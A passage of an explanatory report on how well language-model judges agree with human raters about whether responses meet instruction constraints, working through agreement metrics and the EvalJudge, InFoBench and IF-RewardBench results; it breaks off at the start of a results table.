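# How well language-model judges agree with people on whether a response met its constraints

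## What a judge is asked to decide and how agreement is measured

People who ask a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, for a text usually attach requirements, such as a 200-word limit, a table format or no jargon. To find out how well a model meets such requirements, developers have to check thousands of responses, and many now leave the checking to a second language model. In this method, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", the second model receives the instruction, the response and the requirement, and returns a verdict. The method is cheap and fast, but finding out whether its verdicts are right requires comparing them with verdicts from people or ordinary programs.

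A *constraint* is one requirement that a response either meets or fails. A *judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether a response meets a constraint. A *code check* is a program that decides the same thing, for example by counting words. The *reference label* is the verdict that researchers treat as correct when they score a judge, and a *violation* is a constraint that the response failed according to that label.

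### From an instruction to a list of constraints

Suppose an instruction asks a model to describe a steel water bottle for hikers in at most 50 words, as a bulleted list with exactly three bullets, without the word "durable", and to explain why steel suits long walks. This instruction contains five constraints.

| Constraint | Kind | Can code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Length | Yes, once someone has fixed what counts as a word |
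| A bulleted list | Format | Yes, if the bullet mark is fixed too |
| Exactly three bullets | Counting | Yes, on the same condition |
| No "durable" | Exclusion | Yes, though "durability" needs a ruling |
| Explains why steel suits long walks | Content | No |

Checking the constraint in the last row requires reading the response. A program can search for "steel" and "walk", but a response can contain both words and explain nothing. A small change of wording can also make a constraint impossible to check with code. A string search can confirm that a response avoids the word "durable", but not that it avoids the tone of an advertisement. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case, a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it must first find the titles, and a model may number them, set them in bold or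 put a chatty sentence in front.

Real users rarely write their requirements as a list, so someone has to draw the list up. Wen and colleagues had language models propose one and people correct it. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, had GPT-4 divide each request into a task, its context and its constraints, and inspected 302 of the results by hand. How finely to divide a request is a judgment call. One user in their data wanted a blog post that answered several questions about toasters. The dataset lists ten constraints for this request, but a worked example in one of the prompts lists eight, because it combines a toaster's lifespan with how often to replace it, and electricity use with wattage. Any score that counts constraints depends on such choices. The items are also not always independent. A single plain paragraph about the water bottle fails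 both the format and the counting constraint for one mistake.

Researchers also sort constraints into types, but the types differ between studies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the IFEval benchmark around 25 types that a program can check, including word limits, bullet counts, JSON output, forbidden words and a ban on commas. Wen and colleagues use seven broad categories (numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action) and count a banned keyword as content. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, use eight types based on the kind of checking a constraint requires, and assigned more than one type to 64 of their 653 constraints. A finding that judges do badly on "content" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

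### Three ways to reach a verdict

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, write the judge's task as a function, here with simplified notation:

$$j = \text{Judge}(x, y, r), \qquad j \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the response, $r$ one constraint, and $j = 1$ means satisfied. (Lee and colleagues allow a third label, "partial".) The average of the verdicts over the list gives the response a score, so a response that fails one of five constraints gets 0.8. Many benchmarks also report a harsher figure, the share of instructions on which every constraint passed.

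Ferraz and colleagues print their judging prompts. The simplest explains the task, gives two worked examples about a party invitation, then presents an instruction, a constraint and a response, and allows only two answers, "Constraint followed" or "Constraint not followed". This is one-at-a-time judging, with a separate call for every constraint. A second version asks for a short reason before the verdict. This report calls such text *reasoning*, whether the prompt requests it or the model has a built-in thinking mode. A third version presents all of an instruction's constraints together and asks for a reason and a verdict on each. This is whole-list judging, which takes fewer calls. None of these prompts supplies a word count, so a judge without tools has to check a 50-word limit by estimating or by counting in its reasoning.

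The human raters in the same study had an easier task than the model. Ferraz and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a form that displayed the number of words and sentences under each response. For every constraint, raters ticked yes or no and wrote a justification. They could do a quick web search if the subject was unfamiliar. On length constraints, the study therefore partly compares a model with people who were shown a program's counts.

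Code applies an exact test, but the test doesn't always match what the instruction meant. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that had to end with a given postscript. A model that writes the postscript in bold has complied, but a simple text match fails it because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. They therefore add a second, "loose" check, which tests eight versions of the response, one for each combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. The loose check passes the bolded postscript, but it also passes a 56-word answer to the 50-word instruction if the first line has six words, so the loose score only supplements the strict one.

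### Where the reference labels come from

When code can check a constraint and the benchmark supplies a script, researchers generally use the script's result as the reference. Wen and colleagues did this and had people judge the remaining constraints. Two annotators judged each response independently. A third person reviewed every case where they disagreed and about a third of the others, relabelled where necessary, and resolved the discrepancies through discussion.

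Ferraz and colleagues collected one label from each of two pools of paid raters and added a third themselves. They then reviewed their own label wherever the two raters, GPT-4 and the best version of GPT-4-Turbo did not all agree, which happened for 28.3% of the items. The procedure is sensible, but it has a weakness. Which labels were reviewed depended partly on the answers of the models under test, and an error shared by both raters and both models would not be reviewed.

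A third approach has models settle disagreements over labels. Pan and colleagues had several strong models vote on each constraint, passed unresolved disputes to two more models that read the voters' reasons, and discarded the cases on which those two disagreed. People then labeled a sample of 160 constraints, and their labels matched the models' on 85%. If a judge matches such labels 90% of the time, that score alone doesn't show whether the judge agrees with people more or less often than the labels do.

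### The measures, on one example

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 constraints with reference labels, 850 labelled satisfied and 150 labelled violated. The judge flags 60 of the violations and misses 90. It also flags 20 of the satisfied constraints and passes the other 830. If a violation counts as a positive, the judge has 60 true positives (TP), 90 false negatives (FN), 20 false positives (FP) and 830 true negatives (TN).

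**Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the reference:

$$\frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{890}{1000} = 0.89$$

A rule that calls every constraint satisfied without reading anything would be right 850 times, an accuracy of 0.85. The judge's accuracy is only four points higher than this *always-satisfied baseline*, because it caught 60 violations but raised 20 false alarms, a net gain of 40 correct decisions.

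**Balanced accuracy** averages the accuracy on violated constraints and the accuracy on satisfied ones:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = \frac{0.40 + 0.976}{2} = 0.69$$

The baseline gets 0 on the first term and 1 on the second, hence 0.50, which is also what coin-flipping earns.

**Violation F1** combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags, 60 of 150, or 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

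$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{120}{230} = 0.52$$

**Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. The F1 for "satisfied" is 1660/1770, or 0.94, so macro-F1 is 0.73.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random but at their usual rates. The judge says "satisfied" for 92% of the constraints and the reference does for 85%, so they would coincide on "satisfied" with probability 0.92 × 0.85 and on "violated" with probability 0.08 × 0.15. The sum, $p_e$, is 0.794. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

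$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.89 - 0.794}{1 - 0.794} = 0.47$$

**The Matthews correlation coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables:

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{48{,}000}{96{,}871} = 0.50$$

| Measure | The judge | Always-satisfied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.50 |
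| Violation F1 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.50 | 0 by convention (the formula gives 0/0) |

Ferraz and colleagues helpfully report the baseline alongside their judges, but they give its kappa as −0.09, while Cohen's formula yields exactly zero. Their figure is consistent with Scott's pi, a related statistic that pools the two graders' label rates before computing chance agreement.

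Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, so it can be much lower than the raw figure. Before any discussion, the two annotators of Wen and colleagues agreed on 92% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.67, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.76. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a wider gap for judges that compare chat answers, with exact agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 and a kappa near 0.48. It attributes the gap to three evenly used labels with a chance agreement of one third, but that would put kappa between 0.70 and 0.78. Either the labels were used much less evenly or the two figures come from different calculations. The paper's advice to report a chance-corrected figure beside the raw one is still sound.

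### Which measure to believe

The measures can rank two judges in opposite orders. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), violation F1 and macro-F1. B also scores higher on kappa, calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38), and the two nearly tie on the Matthews coefficient. A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

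Collot and colleagues think A is the better judge because researchers mostly use judges to compare how often different models misbehave, and that comparison depends on the gap between the rate at which a judge flags real violations and the rate at which it flags items without one. Statisticians call this gap Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, (J + 1)/2. Balanced accuracy also stays the same when the share of violations in the test set changes, as long as the judge's two rates do not change. In the worked example, raising the share of violations from 15% to 50% lowers the judge's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.69 and raises its violation F1 from 0.52 to 0.56. At 5% violations, accuracy is 0.95 and F1 is 0.43. Balanced accuracy is 0.69 in all three cases. Wen and colleagues chose the Matthews coefficient so that they could compare constraint types fairly despite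 uneven labels. It varies less than accuracy but still changes, from 0.41 at 5% violations to 0.50 at 15% and 0.46 at 50%.

They also ran 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models to rank. In 75.2% of the contests, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation makes the same assumptions about judging as the argument, so it is more a check on the reasoning than independent evidence for it. B is still preferable for somebody who rewrites every flagged response, because two thirds of A's flags are wrong and most of the effort would be wasted. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is part of F1 but not of balanced accuracy.

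They object to kappa for a different reason. Kappa measures whether two graders are consistent with each other, and they argue that correcting for chance has no purpose once the truth is known. That argument is persuasive when code supplies the truth, but less so when the reference label comes from two students and an inspector, because the truth is then less certain. In that case, kappa at least makes it possible to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement among themselves.

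Whatever the measure, its precision depends much more on the number of violations than on the size of the set. A recall of 0.40 has a 95% margin of about eight points either way if the set contains 150 violations, and about eighteen if it contains 30. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals.

### Human agreement as a comparison point

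A judge can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other, so a kappa of 0.6 between them is not an upper limit for the judge. Suppose two raters each misjudge 10% of clear-cut constraints, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82% of the time. A judge that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

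Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two raters who labelled items with some randomness and a statistical model that learned from their labels. The model agreed with the raters at a kappa of about 0.35, compared with only 0.16 between the raters themselves. The two kinds of agreement were still correlated across runs (0.48, measured on F1), so low human agreement is a sign that the model's agreement may also be low, even though it sets no upper limit. In a second round, the researchers hid some of the raters' information from the model. When that information mattered enough, the model agreed with the raters less than they agreed with each other. A language-model judge may well be in the same position when it cannot do the counting or parsing that a constraint requires. Unlike the simulated model, a prompted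 judge has also usually had no training on the labels of the particular raters it is compared with.

In practice, judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), which covers ratings of images rather than constraints, pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.531. The judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each of the four people, and 0.729 with their majority vote. Only the judge's kappas with individual people are comparable to the human average, because a majority vote is less noisy than any one person's ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge of answer accuracy as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human mean of 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816, so some were above the human mean.

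The comparison also depends on which people are measured. Wen and colleagues measured human performance using annotators and inspectors who had not helped make the labels but followed the same procedure. Their human baseline therefore reflects the reviewed work of a small group, which is harder for a model to match than the work of a single rater.

All of this assumes that there is a right answer and that people miss it only by accident. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, points out that the usual practice makes this assumption and treats differences between raters as noise. The assumption is harmless for a 50-word limit. But two careful readers can disagree about whether a response meets "write with a funny tone", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of an unclear standard, without either being wrong. When they do, no judge can agree with both.

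### What wrong verdicts do to scores and training

Errors on single constraints do not simply wash out in the average. If a model truly violates a share $x$ of its constraints, a judge with recall $TPR$ and false-alarm rate $FPR$ will report

$$y = TPR \cdot x + FPR \cdot (1 - x)$$

and Collot and colleagues derive from this that a true difference $\Delta x$ between two models shrinks to $(TPR - FPR)\,\Delta x$. For the judge of the worked example the factor is 0.40 − 0.024, or 0.38. A model that violates 15% of its constraints appears to violate 8%, one that violates 25% appears to violate under 12%, and a gap of ten points has become one of less than four. The order survives, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. If it is more lenient towards one model's style, the order can flip.

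The judge's errors distort scores for whole instructions more than scores for single constraints. When a response breaks exactly one of five constraints, the judge misses that violation with probability 0.6 and passes each of the other four with probability 0.976. If the errors are independent, the judge passes about 55% of such responses on all five constraints.

In training, developers generate several responses, have a judge score each against the list of constraints, and use the scores as rewards to adjust the model towards the higher-scoring responses. Pan and colleagues list this as one of the places where errors on single constraints spread. The judge above would give 90 of every 150 violations the same reward as compliance. If those 90 cluster in one kind of constraint, such as word limits, training would do little to make the model follow that kind.

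## EvalJudge: early judges compared with human raters on real user requests

Early tests of language models as judges usually presented two responses and asked which was better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 such pairs. In every pair, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, so one choice is correct. Pairs of experts judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 94% of them. In two earlier datasets of people's general preferences, human agreement was 63% and 66%.

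A hundred of the pairs came from existing preference data. Zeng and colleagues designed the other 319 to mislead a judge. In the largest group, they paired a weak model's answer to the instruction with a stronger model's or a person's answer to a similar but different instruction, so the wrong response often read better. They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders, dropped the pairs that most of the eight verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand. ChatGPT's scores on these pairs are therefore low partly because of this filtering.

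With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as first checking whether the response honestly carries out the instruction, raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and its own answer before choosing, and reached 82.8%. Asking for reasoning in addition to the rules lowered the score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the more polished response even more strongly when it reasoned. Newer judges have since come close to the maximum score on LLMBar.

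A pairwise test shows little about how well a judge checks single constraints. Suppose one response to the water-bottle request has 58 words in three bullets and the other is a well-written essay about tents. A judge can correctly choose the first without detecting that it breaks the 50-word limit. A judge that calls every constraint satisfied when asked about each one separately could still do well on such pairs, because choosing the better response doesn't require finding a violation. LLMBar scores therefore don't measure what share of violations a judge catches or how often it raises false alarms.

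### InFoBench and its yes/no questions

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) asked for a verdict on each constraint. They wrote or collected 500 instructions and divided them into 2,250 yes/no questions. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, with a two-sentence summary at the end, became eight questions. A response that deviates even slightly from a constraint gets a "no" on that question.

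The test of GPT-4 as the judge used 50 of the instructions, with responses from five models. Three experts in language technology answered every question, and their majority vote became the reference label. GPT-4 matched this label on 89% of the questions (93% for the easier half of the instructions, 87% for the harder half). The majority vote of three crowd workers matched it on 84%. GPT-4 cost $19.40, the crowd workers $187.50 and the experts an estimated $1,416.

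For single questions, Qin and colleagues report only accuracy, and they do not compare it with a rule that always answers "yes". When they later ran GPT-4 on all 500 instructions with responses from six newer models, it answered "yes" to between 78% and 89% of the questions, depending on the model. The true share of satisfied constraints was probably lower in the test, because its five models included some weaker ones, but always answering "yes" might still have been nearly as accurate as the crowd workers.

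The experts did not always agree either. On 30% to 40% of the questions, they were split on at least two of the five responses. Qin and colleagues set these questions aside before they examined GPT-4's mistakes, reasoning that a judge can't be clearly wrong where people have no consensus. They print six of the remaining mistakes, and in all six GPT-4 said "yes" when the answer was "no":

- It accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters, after the response had announced "a 20 character random alphanumeric string".
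- It accepted six rows of three letters as a 6×6 grid.
- It counted repeated mentions of trees as two types of tree.
- It passed a seven-day painting course that gave a task for each day but no difficulty level, although the question required both.
- It agreed that five ideas for a date catered to different budgets, although the response never estimated the costs.
- It agreed that an eviction notice named the tenant, when the response had only repeated the request and contained no notice.

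GPT-4 could also be too strict. In a separate case study, the request was for a DNA strand with equal numbers of its four building blocks. Two responses contain exactly six of each, as the experts recognised, but GPT-4 marked both as failures. GPT-4 evidently made counting errors in both directions, even if the printed examples suggest otherwise.

Qin and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged better when asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, with its earlier answers in view, than when asked all of them at once or each in isolation, though they give no figures. They also repeated the full evaluation with a newer version of GPT-4. All six models scored four to six points lower but kept the same ranking, so scores from different versions of a judge are not comparable. They didn't compare the newer version with the experts, so it may have been more accurate or merely stricter.

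### How the EvalJudge set was built

Ferraz and colleagues built the RealInstruct dataset from real user requests. They took the first message of each conversation in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then removed messages that were not in English, concerned code or contained no constraints. The hand-checked part of the dataset has 302 instructions and 1,055 constraints. The researchers had to correct 42.4% of the constraint lists that GPT-4 drafted.

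EvalJudge, the set for testing judges, uses 294 of these instructions, with 982 constraints. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, each answered some of the instructions. According to the final labels, their responses satisfied 81.4% of the constraints and violated about 183. No GPT model wrote any responses, so the set can't show whether GPT judges favour their own writing. Mistral and Vicuna also served as judges, and some of the responses they judged were their own.

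The two pools of crowd workers agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for more than two raters, was 0.61 across both pools and the researchers' own labels. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subjective constraints and to constraints that contain several requirements.

### Results for the GPT judges

The table gives the published scores from October 2024. F1 scores are out of 100 and use the researchers' labels as the reference. Kappa measures agreement with the majority of the three human labels. The researchers report running time instead of a price for the open models, which ran on an Amazon cloud server with eight graphics processors.

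| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 | Violation F1 | Kappa | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One at a time | 73.7 | 54.9 | 0.42 | $19.50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole list, with reasoning | 72.0 | 48.5 | 0.36 | $4.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | One at a time | 72.6 | 54.8 | 0.46 | $6.50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | One at a time, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 | 0.50 | $8.30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | One at a time | 51.3 | 16.6 | 0.09 | $1.00 |
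| Mistral 7B | One at a time | 50.4 | 11.4 | 0.02 | 10 min |
| Mistral 7B | One at a time, with reasoning | 53.7 | 21.9 | 0.18 | 26 min |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | One at a time, with reasoning | 63.3 | 39.5 | 0.28 | 236 min |
| Zephyr 7B | One at a time | 48.1 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 11 min |
| Zephyr 7B | One at a time, with reasoning | 48.2 | 10.4 | 0.03 | 49 min |
| Vicuna 7B | One at a time | 47.2 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 9 min |
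| Vicuna 7B | One at a time, with reasoning | 52.1 | 10.2 | 0.04 | 27 min |
| Crowd pool 1 | | 85.1 | 75.9 | 0.77 | $300 |
| Crowd pool 2 | | 80.0 | 66.9 | 0.66 | $300 |
| Always satisfied | | 44.9 | 0 | 0 (printed as −0.09) | |

The crowd pools' kappas are inflated because each pool's label is one of the three votes that determine the majority label. Against the researchers' labels alone, GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning had a kappa of 0.58 and the second pool had 0.60.

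F1 scores are hard to picture, but the published figures make it possible to work out how many violations each judge caught. Let $E$ be the number of wrong verdicts, $F_v$ the violation F1 and $F_s$ the F1 for satisfied constraints, which is twice the macro-F1 minus $F_v$. The definition of F1 then gives

$$TP = \frac{F_v}{2(1-F_v)}\,E, \qquad TN = \frac{F_s}{2(1-F_s)}\,E, \qquad TP + TN + E = 982$$

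For GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning, $F_v$ is 0.655 and $F_s$ is 0.925, so $E$ is about 121 and the judge caught about 115 of the 183 violations. The kappa calculated from these counts is 0.58, which matches the published value.

| Calculated from the published scores | Accuracy | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one at a time | 87% | 42% | 79% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one at a time | 84% | 52% | 58% |
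| GPT-4-Turbo, one at a time, with reasoning | 88% | 63% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one at a time | 76% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 79% | 37% | 42% |
| Crowd pool 1 | 91% | 78% | 74% |
| Crowd pool 2 | 89% | 62% | 73% |
| Always satisfied | 81% | 0% | – |

GPT-4 missed more than half of the violations on EvalJudge, even though its accuracy was close to the 89% that Qin and colleagues had measured for the same version of the model. GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning was barely more accurate overall, but it caught about 50% more violations than GPT-4 and cost less than half as much. It caught about as many violations as the second crowd pool and clearly fewer than the first.

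The calculation doesn't work for every row. A judge with a violation F1 of 48.5 on this set can't have a macro-F1 above 71, but the whole-list row has 72.0. Both Vicuna rows and the plain Zephyr row have the same problem. These judges may have failed to return a readable verdict on some constraints, so that the scores cover only the rest. The whole-list result in particular deserves some caution.

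### What the prompt changed

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that judging constraints one at a time works better than judging them together. They compare whole-list judging with one-at-a-time judging without reasoning, and the macro-F1 scores are nearly equal (72.0 and 72.6). The whole-list prompt asked for reasons, so the fairer comparison is with one-at-a-time judging that also includes reasoning, which scores 7 points higher on macro-F1 and 17 points higher on violation F1, at about twice the cost. This result comes from a single judge, and later studies have tested whole-list judging on more models.

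The benefit of reasoning is harder to isolate. Both prompts that ask for reasons also include a rule, missing from the plain prompt, that a constraint counts as violated if the response doesn't perform the main task. This rule covers cases like the missing eviction notice in Qin and colleagues' list. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's improvement from 72.6 to 79.0 may therefore come from a clearer definition of a violation. Testing the plain prompt with the same rule would have separated the two effects.

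On LLMBar, GPT-4 did worse with reasoning than without it under the same rules. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because LLMBar's misleading pairs give a judge many irrelevant merits to write about, while a question about one constraint leaves less room for them.

### Small open judges and the fine-tuned Mistral

The small open models were close to useless as judges without further training. Vicuna and Zephyr passed almost everything. Mistral caught roughly one violation in fifteen with the plain prompt, and asking for reasoning raised its violation F1 only to 21.9. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a proprietary model, was little better, and was less accurate than a baseline that always answers "satisfied".

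Ferraz and colleagues then trained Mistral to imitate the best judge. They took 842 further instructions with 2,500 constraints, which nobody had checked by hand, and had Mistral write the responses. GPT-4-Turbo supplied a reason and a verdict for each constraint, for about $30 in total. They fine-tuned Mistral on these examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

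Fine-tuning on labels that cost $30 raised violation F1 from 11.4 to 39.5 and macro-F1 from 50.4 to 63.3. The macro-F1 gain closed a little under half of the gap to GPT-4-Turbo. But the fine-tuned model still missed more than 60% of violations, and most of its flags were wrong. Ferraz and colleagues considered it too unreliable for evaluation.

They did find a use for the fine-tuned Mistral as a critic. In their self-correction method, DeCRIM, a model writes a response, a critic checks it against each constraint, and the model revises whatever the critic rejects. With this critic, the share of RealInstruct instructions on which Mistral met every constraint rose from 76.8% to 80.5%. However, GPT-4-Turbo graded the results and the critic was trained on its judgments, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4-Turbo's biases. On IFEval, which is graded by a program, the gain was only 0.7 points.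 When the critic received the correct list of constraints instead of Mistral's own list, the gains were 5.6 points on RealInstruct and 4.8 on IFEval, which is better evidence that even a weak critic can help.

### Constraint types

Ferraz and colleagues sorted RealInstruct's constraints into 22 groups but did not report the judges' errors for each group. Their remark that models struggle with numbers, negations and long lists of constraints is about the models that wrote the responses, not the judges.

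The set would be too small for most comparisons anyway. Only 28 of RealInstruct's 1,055 constraints (2.7%) limit the number of words. Another 3.2% set a number of items, 3.7% concern formatting and 5.3% forbid something. Requests to include particular content make up 26.4%, and a mixed "others" group 28.8%. EvalJudge scores therefore mostly measure how well a judge recognises content, and a judge that misjudged every word limit would score only slightly lower.

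Ferraz and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge Mistral's responses on IFEval, whose constraints can be checked by code. GPT-4's macro-F1 was 62.9, compared with 73.7 on EvalJudge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Mistral violated about a third of IFEval's constraints, but they suggest that GPT-4 was worse at judging code-checkable constraints, which are rare in EvalJudge.

### Did the judges influence the reference labels?

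The researchers reviewed the 28.3% of their labels (about 278) on which the two crowd pools, GPT-4 and the best GPT-4-Turbo judge did not all agree, so the final labels were not fully independent of the two GPT-4 judges. A disagreement from Mistral or GPT-3.5-Turbo alone did not prompt a review, so the procedure could only have favoured the two stronger models.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the effect. A kappa of 0.44 between the crowd pools implies that they disagreed on about 160 constraints. The other 120 or so constraints that the researchers reviewed were included only because a GPT judge had disagreed with both pools. The researchers' final labels contradicted both pools on about 21 constraints. They therefore kept the crowd workers' label in roughly 100 of the 120 cases, so there is little sign that they deferred to the models.

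The researchers' labels differ from the majority vote on only 21 constraints, but these are harder to interpret. GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning has a kappa of 0.50 with the majority vote and 0.58 with the researchers' labels, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on nearly all of the 21. It may have been right where the crowd workers were wrong, or its disagreement may have prompted the researchers to change labels they would otherwise have kept. The researchers did not use the plain prompt's verdicts to select labels for review, and with that prompt the same model agreed with them on only about a third of the 21.

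If all of these labels were wrong, GPT-4-Turbo's kappa would be about 0.50 instead of 0.58. It would still be far ahead of the open models, but the claim that it matched the second crowd pool would be weaker. The researchers' label also decided the majority vote on the 160 constraints where the pools disagreed, which adds further uncertainty. The researchers could have avoided the problem by completing their labels before anyone ran a judge.

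### Later judges

Newer models have replaced all the judges in these three studies, so the scores describe judging in 2023 and 2024. *LIFT* (2026) includes a more recent test of similar design, with human labels for 305 constraints, 78 of them violated. Showing the judge only the part of the response that a constraint applies to raised macro-F1 by about 11 to 19 points, depending on the model. The weakest judge with the shortened text did better than the strongest judge with the full response, but still fell well short of human agreement.

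## IF-RewardBench: how well judges detect violated constraints

The roughly 183 violations in EvalJudge all came from two small models, so they are too few and too uniform to show where judges go wrong. Wen and colleagues published a much larger set, IF-RewardBench, in March 2026 and presented it at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It contains 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average, which gives about 32,000 verdicts to check, including about 8,000 on violations.

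### Instructions, responses and labels

The researchers gathered about 24,600 instructions from 14 public benchmarks, real applications and DeepSeek-R1, a model they used to make simple user requests harder by adding constraints. They removed near-duplicates and kept only clear, difficult instructions, which left 842. Of these, 393 are single requests. Another 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, so a constraint from an earlier turn may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes.

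For each instruction, one model wrote all eight responses, so they resemble each other in style and a judge can't do well just by preferring the better writer. Preferring the longer response doesn't help either, since it is the better one in 49% of the pairs. This setup also resembles training, where a judge scores several attempts by the same model.

About a quarter of IF-RewardBench's instructions (218) come from three benchmarks that supply a script for every constraint, so code produced those labels. Two earlier benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE, use only code-checkable constraints for their instruction-following tests. Two annotators and an inspector labelled the remaining responses in IF-RewardBench, with an initial kappa of 0.67 between the annotators. In a later round, annotators reviewed the verdicts while comparing responses, and their kappa with the final labels was 0.87. They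 could see the earlier verdicts and justifications in that round, and accepting a reasoned verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. The 0.87 therefore shows that few people objected to the labels, but it doesn't show that a new pair of annotators would reproduce them.

### Ranking responses with Kendall's tau

A judge's verdicts can also put responses in order, by the share of constraints that each one satisfies. To test such rankings, the researchers needed pairs of responses with a known order. By their rule, response $v$ outranks response $u$ only if it is at least as good on every constraint $k$ and better on at least one:

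$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for all } k, \qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for some } k$$

where $j$ is the reference label, 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated. Economists call this relation Pareto dominance. Four answers to the water-bottle request show how it works.

| Response | At most 50 words | Bulleted list | Three bullets | No "durable" | Explains steel | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
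| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A outranks the other three, and B outranks C because C makes the same mistake as B plus another. D satisfies more constraints than C, but C has the right number of bullets and D doesn't. The rule leaves this pair unordered, as it does every pair whose order depends on how much weight each constraint deserves.

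Two annotators then checked each ordered pair. They dropped a pair if, for example, both responses broke the same constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly, or if the lower-ranked one was better written. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, 9,145 in total.

Kendall's tau measures how well a judge's ranking matches the reference order. The benchmark uses the version called tau-b, which allows for ties. For $P$ pairs with a reference order, of which the judge orders $C$ correctly, reverses $R$ and ties $T$, it is

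$$\tau_b = \frac{C - R}{\sqrt{P\,(P - T)}}$$

Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. Suppose a judge misses every violation of the word limit and makes no other mistake. It gives A and B 1.0, and C and D 0.8. It orders three of the four pairs correctly and ties A with B, so tau is 3/√12, or 0.87. It still ranks B above C, even though it missed the word limit violation in both, because the two mistakes cancel out. Tau therefore doesn't penalize a judge for making the same mistake on both responses in a pair, while violation F1 counts both mistakes in full. A judge that marks every constraint as satisfied ties every pair, which makes the formula 0/0, and by convention the score is 0.

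### How close judges came to people

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. Eight are reward models, which can only rate or compare whole responses. The other 14 are general language models, which received the whole list of constraints in one call. The prompt came from *IF-CRITIC* (2025), an earlier project by largely the same team, and required an explanation and then a verdict for each constraint. The people whose results appear in the table did not help make the labels.

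| Judge (March 2026) | F1 on satisfied constraints | Violation F1 | Tau |
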